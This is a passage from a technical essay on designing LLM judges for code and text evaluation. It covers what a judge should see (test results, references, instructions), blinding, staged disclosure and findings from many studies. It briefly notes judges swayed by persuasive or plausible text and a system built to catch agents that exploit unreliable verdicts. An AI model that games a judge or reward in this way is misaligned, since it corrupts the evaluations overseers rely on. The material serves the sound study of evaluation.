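How much blinding helps depends on the size of each part. Suppose k is 0.5 for the informed judge in the example. If k₂ is 0.1, blinding restores the intended ranking, with A at 0.66 and B at 0.652. If k₂ is 0.2, B still scores higher, at 0.664 to A's 0.66, even though blinding has removed more than half of the spillover.

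Current models are good enough at finding bugs for this to matter. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. They were asked to find faults, though, and a judge asked only about readability might find fewer. In mathematics, a judge that recognises a correct final answer may overlook the bad reasoning that led to it, a bias that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as "fallacy oversight".

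The same models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. A blind judge may therefore wrongly suspect that working code is incorrect and give it a lower readability score. In the formula, the spillover that remains after blinding depends on the judge's own estimate of correctness instead of C. Telling the judge that the code had passed its tests might remove the suspicion, so blinding could make the scores of some correct responses less accurate. The case for a blind judge is stronger when disclosure has a large effect on the scores and the judge's own guesses have a small one.

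### A blind protocol in use

Andrejev (2026), in *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, used a blind judge to compare models that edit code by rewriting the whole file with models that make a series of small search-and-replace edits. Andrejev trained two small models each way and tested the four resulting systems on about 1,790 tasks each. The tasks used Dart, the language of the Flutter app toolkit, and the programmatic check was Dart's static analyser.

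The judge, GPT-4.1, saw the instruction, the original file and one edited file. The prompt left out the name of the model that made the edit, the editing method, whether the file had passed the analyser, and the reference solution, which the dataset contained for every task. The judge rated 7,161 edited files from 1 to 5 on three criteria: whether the edit did what the user asked, whether the code was correct, and how good the code was.

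Files passed the analyser far more often when the model rewrote them whole than when it edited them in steps. The pass rates were 80.2% and 34.7% for Rainbow-Pony, a model trained from scratch, and 90.0% and 50.1% for a version of Qwen2.5-Coder. But a pass rate treats all passing files as equal. To see whether they were, Andrejev selected tasks on which both methods had produced a passing file and the step-by-step edits had gone smoothly. This left 390 pairs for Rainbow-Pony and 688 for Qwen.

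| Judge's average rating | Rainbow-Pony, small edits | Rainbow-Pony, whole file | Qwen, small edits | Qwen, whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did what the user asked | 3.44 | 3.89 | 4.36 | 4.72 |
| Correctness | 3.71 | 4.14 | 4.36 | 4.75 |
| Code quality | 3.96 | 4.46 | 4.52 | 4.82 |

The judge rated the rewritten files higher on every criterion, a difference the analyser had missed. Its scores also helped show where small edits could compete with full rewrites. Rainbow-Pony averaged 5.5 edits on tasks where the judge preferred its step-by-step version on at least two of the three criteria, compared with 8.9 on the other tasks. Qwen showed the same pattern.

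It is less clear that the code-quality ratings measured something separate from correctness. Static analysis can confirm that a button's code is well formed, but not that the button does what the user wanted. Two files that both pass can therefore differ in correctness, and the judge rated them as if they did. The prompt also asked for a correctness score alongside the quality score, so the judge had to form an opinion on correctness, which blinding is supposed to keep in the background. Some of the difference in code-quality ratings may reflect the judge's inferences about correctness. A system that added all three ratings to the pass rate would count correctness more than once.

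A stricter design would run tests to establish correctness and ask the judge only about quality. Andrejev did not compare the judge's ratings with human ones, and no second judge rated the same files while seeing the analyser's result. The study is good evidence that a blind protocol is practical on a large scale, but it cannot show that blinding improved the ratings.

Researchers also blind judges to test how well they judge. A judge that can see the correct label may simply repeat it, and its agreement with the label would then not measure its ability. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), several models judged solutions to programming problems from the problem statement and source code, and no request included the known correct labels.

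### Fluent but wrong responses

An obvious objection to keeping the judge blind is that it may praise a response it does not know is wrong. Judges are vulnerable to confident, well-written errors. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that assess answers to questions about images. Adding a plausible explanation, while keeping the image, question and answer the same, shifted their judgments about as much, on average, as adding text written to persuade them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work by Wu and Aji in which judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and justified the choice by praising the style.

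A judge can be right to praise a wrong response. If the criterion is readability and the faulty parse_date is easy to read, it should get a high mark. The judge would be wrong only if it called the function correct, and in this arrangement a program checks correctness.

The program's score also already lowers the total for incorrect responses. If correctness has a weight of 0.6 and the judge's score a weight of 0.4, a response that fails every test totals at most 0.4, while one that passes every test totals at least 0.6. Whenever correctness has the larger weight, even a well-written response that fails every test ranks below one that passes them all. If the judge also lowered its score for failed tests, the total would count the same fault twice.

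The protection is weaker when a response fails only a few tests. The faulty parse_date passes nineteen out of twenty, so C is 0.95 and the failed test lowers the total score by 0.03. An extra 0.3 points on the judge's five-point scale would offset that. A designer who thinks this is too lenient for a function that accepts impossible dates can change how the program scores it, for example by giving the leap-year test more weight. That would fix the problem for every response, whereas an informed judge might penalise the bug heavily in one response and barely at all in the next.

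None of this helps with errors that the program doesn't check. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests, and C contains no penalty for faults of that kind or for the false claim in parse_date's explanation. A blind judge that misses the leap-year bug has no reason to doubt that claim, and may give the explanation full marks for accuracy as well as clarity.

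## The case for showing different information for different criteria

Seeing the failed test for the year 1900 helps a judge assess the accuracy of parse_date's explanation, but it may distort the same judge's readability score. A third position is therefore to decide separately for each criterion what the judge should see.

The designer first splits the evaluation into items that each ask one thing. If code can settle an item, no judge scores it. If an item depends on a fact that the judge may get wrong, the judge receives evidence of that fact. For every other item, the judge sees only the task, its source material and the relevant part of the response. For parse_date, the division might look like this:

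| Item | Grader | What the grader uses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function convert valid dates and reject impossible ones? | Program | The function's results on the twenty tests |
| Is the code readable? | Judge | The request and the code |
| Is the explanation clear? | Judge | The request and the explanation |
| Is the explanation accurate? | Judge | The request, the code, the explanation and the full test output |

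Each judged item needs its own call to the model. In a shared call, the judge could also use the test output when scoring readability, and its score on one item could influence its score on the next.

### Dividing by type of task

AI developers already vary what a judge sees, but often by task rather than by criterion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early example from training. Code scored responses to mathematics problems with fixed answers and programming problems with test cases. A reward model, which is trained to score responses, scored the rest. If a question had a correct answer that could take many forms, the reward model checked whether the response matched it. For creative writing, the reward model saw only the question and the response.

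The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar division in a training stage that covered more than 20 tasks. Rules checked things like format. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older model, scored some responses against a reference answer, which let it accept correct responses that a strict rule would have rejected. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scored responses without a reference and was meant to make Qwen3 more helpful and engaging.

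One of the two model-based rewards comes from a general model that follows a prompt and sees a reference answer. The other comes from a model that was trained on preferences and doesn't see a reference. Any difference in how well they work could therefore come from the reference or from the type of model. The preference-trained model may also reward correctness without a reference, because people tend to prefer correct answers. Dividing by task also can't help with parse_date, where a single response raises both kinds of questions.

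### What judges see in four working systems

The Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team's *SearchArt* (2026) trains an AI agent to answer difficult questions by searching the web. It scores answers with a "rule-first, judge-fallback" method. Code first compares the agent's answer with the reference, for instance by checking for an exact match or equal numbers. If the rules are inconclusive, perhaps because the answer uses another name for the same person or is in another language, a judge sees the question, answer and reference and returns a score from 0 to 1.

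In *SearchArt*'s formula as written, the rules either confirm an answer or return no result. A plainly wrong answer would therefore also go to the judge, so the judge's leniency still matters. The team built a separate auditing system to catch unreliable verdicts and agents that exploit them. Code alone scores whether the agent's tool calls were valid and whether it took a reasonable number of turns. *SearchArt* is a good example of using a judge only where code is not enough, but its judge assesses only correctness, so there is no quality score for the reference to distort.

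Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, withhold the correct answer from one judge while giving it to another on the same task. Their agent analyses data by writing code, stating findings as separate claims and drawing conclusions from them. GPT-4o-mini does all the judging, with a different prompt for each job:

| What the judge scores | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Final answer to a closed question | The question, the correct answer and the agent's claims |
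| Findings on an open question | The question, the claims and a short summary of the evidence the agent gathered |
| One step of inference | The question, the premises, the agent's reasoning and the conclusion |

The third prompt tells the judge to ignore whether the final answer is correct. If the agent's premise is that sales rose after a price cut, and it concludes that the cut caused the rise, the judge should reject the step even if the conclusion is true. A fourth score, the share of the agent's code that runs without errors, needs no judge.

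In *VeriGraph*, training with all these scores gave an overall score of 73.7 across four benchmarks, compared with 65.4 when only the final answer earned a reward. The model scored 70.4 before this stage of training, so rewarding only the final answer made it worse. This suggests that scoring the steps as well is valuable. But the full version added both the judge's scores for inference and the code-execution score, so the comparison does not separate their effects. It also does not show whether the judge of inference would have done worse if it had seen the correct answer.

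For some criteria, extra information changes the question the judge is answering. *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a speech model that can listen, talk and use software tools at the same time. Suppose a user asks whether a flight is on time, and the model says yes before the lookup has returned. If the lookup then confirms it, a judge with the complete log might call the answer accurate. Chen and colleagues want to penalise that answer, because the model had no evidence when it spoke.

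Their judge therefore sees only the spoken words and the tool results that had arrived by then. It is instructed to count an answer without evidence as fabricated, "even if coincidentally true", and to assess factual correctness separately from fluency, so that a filler word does not make a correct figure count as an error. For each request it considers answered, the judge must quote the relevant words and cite the result that supports them. Code then checks that the quote is genuine, that the result arrived before the words were spoken and that the numbers agree, reading "three nine five" as 395. Code also compares the model's tool calls with the correct ones, so the judge does not need to see the correct calls.

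A designer can also hide part of the response. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train models to report how confident they are, so that a user can set aside doubtful answers. Each response contains reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence score. On some benchmarks, Luo and colleagues check correctness by exact matching, with a mathematics checker or by running the code. On others, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct receives the question, the correct answer and the trained model's answer, and replies yes or no. They withhold the reasoning from this judge "to avoid potential biases".

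Hiding the reasoning from the judge is a sensible precaution, since plausible explanations have misled judges in other experiments. But it suits only judges that grade the final answer, because a judge that checks each step needs to see the reasoning.

### Staged disclosure

Another design, staged disclosure, controls when the judge sees the evidence. The judge first scores every item blind, and the system stores those scores before revealing the verdict or the test output. The judge may then revise its scores, but the system logs every change with a reason.

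Forensic science has a similar procedure for examiners who compare fingerprints or handwriting. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners reviewed prints they had judged before. They changed 17% of their judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Neither fact affects whether two prints match, so a laboratory can withhold such information.

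The suspect's fingerprint is a harder case because the examiner needs it for the comparison, but seeing it first may influence which features the examiner finds in a blurred print from the crime scene. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner records the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. The examiner can then make only limited changes and must document them. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI laboratory's increased use of this order to its earlier false identification of Brandon Mayfield. Official investigators found that circular reasoning had contributed to that error.

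An expanded version of the method covers all the relevant information in a case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* says that examiners should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, would study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

Critics of these restrictions argue that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports this objection and Bill Thompson's partial answer to it. In a mathematical analysis, Thompson found that if irrelevant information lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. His argument concerns irrelevant information, but test output is relevant to whether the explanation of parse_date is accurate. The forensic approach would be to withhold the output when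 the judge scores readability and reveal it late when scoring accuracy.

Suppose a judge gives parse_date 4 for readability and its explanation 5 for both clarity and accuracy. After seeing the test output, the judge justifiably lowers accuracy to 2, citing the test for the year 1900. If it also lowers readability to 3, the log will show that the test output affected that score too, and the system can reject the lower readability score because the code hasn't changed. A program could also confirm that any test the judge cites exists and failed, much as *Duopra* checks its judge's quotes.

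The log can also help to measure spillover. In the earlier formula, k₁ is the part of spillover that comes from the stated verdict. If S₀ is the blind quality score, S₁ is the score after the judge learns the verdict, and C is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

S₁ − S₀ = k₁(C − 0.5)

k₁ therefore equals the average change after a pass minus the average change after a fail. If readability scores rise by 0.3 points after a pass and fall by 0.3 after a fail, the difference is 0.6 points. A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so k₁ is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. This may underestimate k₁ for a judge that sees the verdict from the start, because a judge that has already given a score may tend to keep it.

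### Evidence from model judges

No published experiment appears to have had a model judge score a response blind, learn the verdict and then make logged changes. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes the closest test, which uses a different order. The judge solves the task before seeing any response, then accepts only responses that match its own solution.

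Gozel had a language model write solutions to small Python tasks in batches of eight, using the two best-scoring solutions as the starting point for the next batch. Half of each score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Each condition had two runs of 96 solutions each. Gozel then ran hidden tests to find wrong solutions that had scored at least 0.8, and found them in two of the four tasks.

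| Task | Wrong solutions with high scores, ordinary judging | Wrong solutions with high scores, judge solves first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing written durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Solving the task first worked perfectly on the interval task but backfired on the duration task, where the judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, a mistake much like the one in parse_date. The success on the interval task may have been partly luck. The judge's recorded solution was correct, but in a separate check the judge solved the task in only one of three attempts.

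In staged disclosure, having the judge commit to scores early preserves its mistakes as well as its independence. A judge that treats every fourth year as a leap year will give the explanation full marks for accuracy in the blind stage. The second stage must therefore allow a large correction to the accuracy score but little or no change to the readability score.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) comes closer to the locking step. Its system stores a coded fingerprint of each judge's score, called a hash, before revealing which model wrote the response. Anyone can later check the published score against the hash, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. Across 58 questions and seven judge models, revealing the writer's identity had a negligible effect on scores for factual questions but a significant effect on scores for politically sensitive ones. Seeing a test result may affect a judge differently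 from learning who wrote the response.

A judge that returns to its stored score could anchor on it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that showing a judge an earlier score compromises its independence. The score in that experiment was a random number presented as a previous evaluation, and a judge might treat its own score differently. If it does anchor on its own score, the verdict would have less influence on its readability score, but the judge would also be too slow to correct its accuracy score.

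### Problems with dividing by criterion

Some criteria overlap with correctness. Suppose parse_date calls a helper named is_leap_year, which returns true for 1900 even though 1900 was not a leap year. The name is easy to read but misleading. A programmer could reasonably count that as a readability problem, and a judge would have to know about the bug to notice the problem. The designer can define readability as ease of reading and cover misleading names under another criterion, but that is a choice about what to value, and other programmers may disagree with it.

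Even *VeriGraph* does not fully separate its criteria. Its prompt for open questions combines relevance, depth and logical soundness in one score. The evidence summary helps the judge assess soundness, but the judge sees it when assessing relevance too. Separate prompts also do not prevent spillover when a judge scoring readability finds the bug by itself.

Extra calls also cost money. The division for parse_date needs three judge calls instead of one, and two of the three repeat the code. Staged disclosure needs at least two calls, and the second repeats most of the first. *VeriGraph* suggests that the expense can be manageable. Its agent makes eight attempts at each task, typically with no more than ten inference steps each, so a task can require 88 judge calls instead of eight. Jin and colleagues still report that the judging overhead stays within roughly 1.3 times the cost of running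 the agent's attempts in training that rewards only the final answer. They limit the overhead by using a small judge model and batching its requests. Judging would make up a larger share of the total cost if the judge were expensive and the responses short.

A team that wants to show a judge different information for different criteria will probably have to write and maintain its own prompts. Gozel examined the default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 meant for tasks with answers that a judge could work out in advance. All 24 put the question, the response and any reference into a single call and asked for an overall judgment.

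The most serious risk is assigning an item to the wrong group. If a blind judge scores the accuracy of an explanation, it lacks the evidence that would expose a false claim. Evidence that is too brief can cause the same problem. *VeriGraph* limits its summary for open questions to six messages of 280 characters each, which may leave out the calculation behind a claim.

The opposite mistake is to give the judge information that its item does not need. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an example from its own study. The judges scored AI models' descriptions of short animated clips, and the researchers planned to compare the results with average scores for people. But the judging prompt included an expected score range, such as "4-5", based on those same averages. The researchers concluded that this pulled scores upward and made the comparison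 partly circular. They removed the range, left the rest of the prompt unchanged and had the same judges rescore the same responses.

A designer can use the same method to check an assignment. The judge scores a sample of responses with and without the disputed evidence, and people rate the same sample. If the evidence brings the judge's scores closer to the human ratings, the judge probably needs it for that item. If it mainly raises the scores of responses that passed their tests and lowers the others, without improving agreement, it is probably causing spillover. When the item being scored is readability, the human raters should not see the test results, because outcome bias could lead them to favour responses that passed.

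## When a reference answer helps and when it misleads

For the input "05/03/2024", parse_date has only one correct output, but the code and the explanation can take many acceptable forms. A judge can therefore use a reference output to determine whether an output is correct. A reference explanation is only one example of a good explanation, and a judge that treats it as the standard may reject a sound one that makes different points.

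*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, published in October 2026 by three authors at the company Hosho, tested both situations. The team changed what the judge saw and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper calls a judge "blind" if it lacks the source material that the response had to respect. In some experiments, a blind judge does not see the task either. A judge that sees a news article but no reference summary still counts as "informed."

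### News summaries

FRANK is a collection of machine-written news summaries in which human annotators labelled each sentence as factually correct or faulty. Every article also comes with a summary written by a person. The judge looked for errors in 310 of the machine-written summaries, which contained 320 faulty sentences and 312 correct ones. The team measured its performance by balanced accuracy:

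B = ½ (share of faulty sentences flagged + share of correct sentences left alone)

A judge that flags every sentence catches every fault but clears no correct sentence, so its B is ½ (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect judge scores 1.

| What the judge saw with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
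| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

With nothing to check against, the judge flagged almost every sentence. Showing it the article prevented most of this over-flagging, but adding the reference summary brought most of it back. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that really were faulty, rose from 0.544 to 0.739 with the article, then fell to 0.579 when the judge also had the reference, losing 82% of the gain. The reference alone did no better than showing the judge nothing.

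The likely reason is that two good summaries of one article can select different facts. Suppose an article reports that a fire closed a school for two days and caused £40,000 of damage. The reference mentions only the closure, and the machine-written summary mentions only the damage. A judge that compares the two summaries finds no support for the £40,000 and flags a true sentence, even though the figure is in the article. The Hosho paper suggests that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but it does not test that explanation.

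Running the conditions with a reference twice more gave nearly the same scores. However, the finding rests on one dataset and one judge. A small language model matched each of the judge's complaints to a sentence, and no person checked the matches, although a stricter matching rule put the four conditions in the same order. Errors in the references may also have caused some of the damage. FRANK draws on the news datasets XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, and *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have questioned whether the summaries in both are faithful to their articles.

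### Questions with one right answer

The result reversed on HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions that each come with a correct answer, an invented one and a passage of background knowledge. Over 500 pairs of answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 when it also saw the background knowledge and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead. Adding the reference answer to the background knowledge raised the score by 0.051.

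Part of this advantage arose because the correct answers under review repeated the reference, so the judge could approve them by matching the words. It wrongly flagged 4.4% of correct answers with the reference, against 15% with the background knowledge. The invented answers are a fairer test because they match neither the reference nor the background knowledge. The gap there was small, with the judge catching 88.2% of them with the reference and 85.0% with the background knowledge. About three quarters of the reference's lead in balanced accuracy came from the correct answers.

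A match with the reference is strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Real responses seldom repeat the reference word for word, and some questions that seem to have one answer have several. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging against references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The same study looked at 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect but human annotators found factually right. Judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

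Gaps and errors in references are common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checking in model training, describes a study in which, of the answers marked wrong for one model, 16.4% were correct. They had been marked wrong because the stored answer was incomplete or the comparison failed to recognise an equivalent one. The review also reports that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

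Even a correct reference can make a judge too strict. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 AI-written answers to school and textbook physics questions, with and without the official solution. Three people marked the same answers. Including the solution lowered the models' average error from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks. It also reduced from 13 to 2 the number of answers that got full marks from all five models but zero from the human markers. However, the number that got zero from all five models but full marks from the human markers rose from 9 to 12.

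Those counts are small, but the pattern makes sense. A correct solution can help a model catch a wrong number that looks plausible. It doesn't help a model that is too strict about rounding or wording, and may make it stricter by giving it a template to mark against. Even without the solution, all five models rejected an answer of 9.361 yards where the textbook gave 9.4.

### What a blind judge must still see

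Withholding the instruction from a judge is very different from withholding a reference answer, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* shows how much damage it can do when a model acts on the judge's advice. The study used IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet a total of 1,664 requirements. A judge reported faults, the model that had written the response revised it while still able to see the instruction, and the program checked the requirements again.

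| What the model received before revising | Requirements met afterwards | Requirements newly broken |
|---|---|---|
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% | 331 |
| Only the request to revise | 87% | 56 |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% | 64 |
| The program's own list of failures | 90% | 13 |

The responses had met 84% of the requirements before revision, so advice from the judge without the instruction left them worse than before, and also worse than no advice did. Of the 331 requirements that the models went on to break, that judge had wrongly complained about 185. The models broke the other 146 while making changes elsewhere. Over three rounds of advice and revision on a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%.

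In the parse_date example, a judge that has not seen the request could lead the model to "repair" the day-first reading the user asked for.

Most real judges see the request, the requirements, or both, so the team also tried a milder version. The judge saw the user's request without the checkable requirements, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. Its advice still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, advice lowered the share by 9.2 points without the instruction and raised it by 7.1 points with it.

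A more capable judge does not make up for missing source material either. Three judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. Without the documents, their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.565 to 0.587, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring highest. With the documents, even the weakest judge reached 0.775. The judge may not need the whole source, however. On another dataset, a judge given only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims kept 98% of its ability to find errors, but raised slightly more false alarms.

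These results support giving every quality judge the instruction and the source material, whatever else the designer withholds. They are not evidence against hiding test results or reference answers, because the judges that failed lacked other information. The experiment also does not show how the instruction affects a readability score, because the program measured whether responses met requirements.

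The paper's measurements are better supported than its theory, which draws on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. The authors wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the theory's numerical predictions failed. Both predictions about reference summaries held, but the authors wrote them after seeing some of the FRANK results. They planned the HaluEval comparison and the test with hidden requirements only after the main experiments, though they ran each three times with similar results.

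### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge's own answer to a question can conflict with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by replacing the correct references for questions from four factual datasets with wrong ones. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible but false answers written by GPT-5. The researchers discarded any plausible replacement that at least one of their thirteen judges accepted as true.

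They then wrote two responses to each question, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. The judge had to mark a response correct if it agreed with the reference in its prompt, so with a false reference it had to accept the false response and reject the true one. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, where most judges had their largest drops.

| Judge | True reference (random test) | Random false reference | True reference (plausible test) | Plausible false reference |
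|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Most of GPT-4o's errors came from rejecting responses that matched the false reference. When SciQ references were randomly replaced, it accepted only 14.0% of these responses. In another example, the question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the response named the actor Bing Russell. The judge marked the response incorrect because the real answer is Shere Khan.

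Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference helped only partly. With random replacements for the reference answers, its loss of accuracy on SciQ fell from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because reasoning gave it more opportunity to recall the true answer.

The researchers concluded that judges rely on their own knowledge over the reference. In a further test that supports this, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer to the question. But the test also suggests the problem is limited, because the judge graded about as accurately with the true reference, which contradicted its answer, as with its own answer. Some of these disagreements may have been only differences in wording, but a judge still seems more likely to override a reference that looks absurd than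 one that corrects an ordinary mistake. This fits *No Free Labels*, where correct references helped judges most on questions they had answered wrongly.

The figures measure how closely a judge follows the reference, whether or not the reference is true. If the reference names Bing Russell as the enemy of Mowgli, a judge that rejects that answer is violating its instructions but is right about the book. Overriding the reference protects an evaluation when the reference is wrong, but does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

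Yeadon and colleagues found the opposite in their physics experiment. They corrupted the official solutions, for example by reversing a sign or multiplying the answer by ten, and asked the same models to mark against them. The average error rose to 31.6% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% when the models had no solution. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks. The prompt included instructions to be strict, but also to credit a clearly correct alternative method.

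The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the judge followed false answers in both. GPT-5 followed false references almost perfectly in the first experiment, which counted this as success. GPT-5.2 followed false solutions in the second, which counted this as failure and measured an average error of 38.1%. A misplaced decimal point in a physics solution is also harder to notice than an actor's name in a question about *The Jungle Book*. Older judges often ignored false references that contradicted their training, but a designer cannot rely on newer ones to do the same, so an error in the reference is likely to cause an error in the score.

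### Why references still helped on open-ended tasks

The FRANK result seems hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' finding that references made judges more accurate on open-ended instructions and improved the models those judges trained. The difference is partly due to the tasks. Their benchmarks mixed open-ended requests with coding and mathematics, where a reference comes closer to defining the right answer and the training gains were substantial.

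That cannot be the whole explanation, because references also helped their judges with summaries. In one of their five datasets, the task is to choose which of two summaries better follows an instruction. Eleven judges agreed with the human choice 74.5% of the time with a reference and 71.0% without one. An earlier study, *HREF* (2024), found that human-written responses helped GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo judge summaries but did not help Llama models.

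The prompts also differed. Shi and colleagues described the reference to the judge as an example of a successful response and explained how to use it. With an older prompt that offered less guidance, accuracy on the same summaries was 70.8% both with and without the reference. In the FRANK experiment, the prompt stayed the same apart from the added material, so the judge probably had little guidance on how a reference summary differs from a source. But guidance alone may not have prevented the false alarms. Shi and colleagues also discouraged material beyond the reference, which could lead a judge to penalise the £40,000 in the school example.

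The measure probably matters more. Suppose a judge subtracts a penalty r for every fact that the reference does not mention. If q is a summary's true quality and m is the number of such facts, the judge's score is

S = q − rm

and the difference between two summaries is

S₁ − S₂ = (q₁ − q₂) − r(m₁ − m₂)

If two summaries contain the same number of extra facts, the judge penalizes them equally and still ranks the better one higher. Shi and colleagues measured whether the judge preferred the response that people preferred, so equal penalties didn't affect the result. On FRANK, the judge had to accept or reject each sentence, so any unfair penalty could make it flag a correct sentence as an error. Penalizing extra facts can therefore make a list of errors unreliable even when it doesn't change a ranking.

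Penalties for departing from the reference can reverse a ranking when one response departs further than the other. If summary A has a quality of 0.8 and three facts that aren't in the reference, and summary B has a quality of 0.7 and one such fact, a penalty of 0.1 per fact gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.6. The worse summary wins because it is closer to the reference. This may be one reason references helped less on creative tasks for one of the two models that Shi and colleagues trained.

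Their training results also suggest that a reference works better as guidance than as a template. A version of the Llama model rewarded for using the same words as the reference scored 56.4 on AlpacaEval, 11 points below the version trained with a judge that saw no reference.

Marked examples can bring a judge's marks closer to those people usually give without improving how it ranks the work. Yeadon and colleagues also had the five models mark 55 sets of short physics essays. When the models saw marked examples, their average mark rose from 52.4 to 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3, and the error of their combined marks fell from 13.4 points to 3.2. Yet their ranking of the essays had effectively no correlation with the human ranking (0.03). The human markers barely agreed with one another either, with an average correlation of 0.05, so there was no dependable ranking for the models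 to match.

If the judge sees a reference answer when it grades the explanation for parse_date, the prompt should include a note that a statement is not false just because the reference omits it.

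## What judges do with test results and stated verdicts

A judge can check full test output against the code and the user's request. If it sees only the word "failed", it has no details to check. It can search the code for a fault, but if it finds none, it must believe or reject the verdict.

Most experiments have tested bare claims like this. Judges usually follow these claims, so they judge more accurately when a claim is true and less accurately when it is false.

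### Official test results

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied how well language models review the work of a stronger coding agent. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix issues in ten Python projects, and used the projects' official tests to decide which attempts were acceptable. Of these, 101 attempts failed, and 76 of those left out required behaviour. For example, one issue required the web framework Django to accept only True or False for a certain query option. The agent's patch checked whether the value equalled True or False, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1.

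Reviewers easily miss omissions like this. Six models from an earlier generation or a smaller size class than GPT-5.4 reviewed the patches and could accept, reject or answer "uncertain". The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted all nine patches with omissions in a practice set when it was given only the issue and the patch.

Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of extra information. The first was a set of notes from their software, which matched the changed code to the issue's requirements and warned of possible omissions without checking whether the warnings were true. The second was a statement of whether the patch had passed the official tests, with no details of the tests. For each reviewer, the team used 32 patches to decide whether to keep the unchecked warnings in the prompt alongside the official results, then tested the reviewer on the other 122 patches, 90 of which were faulty.

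| Reviewer | Faulty patches rejected, unchecked notes | Acceptable patches rejected, unchecked notes | Faulty patches rejected, official results | Acceptable patches rejected, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
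| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

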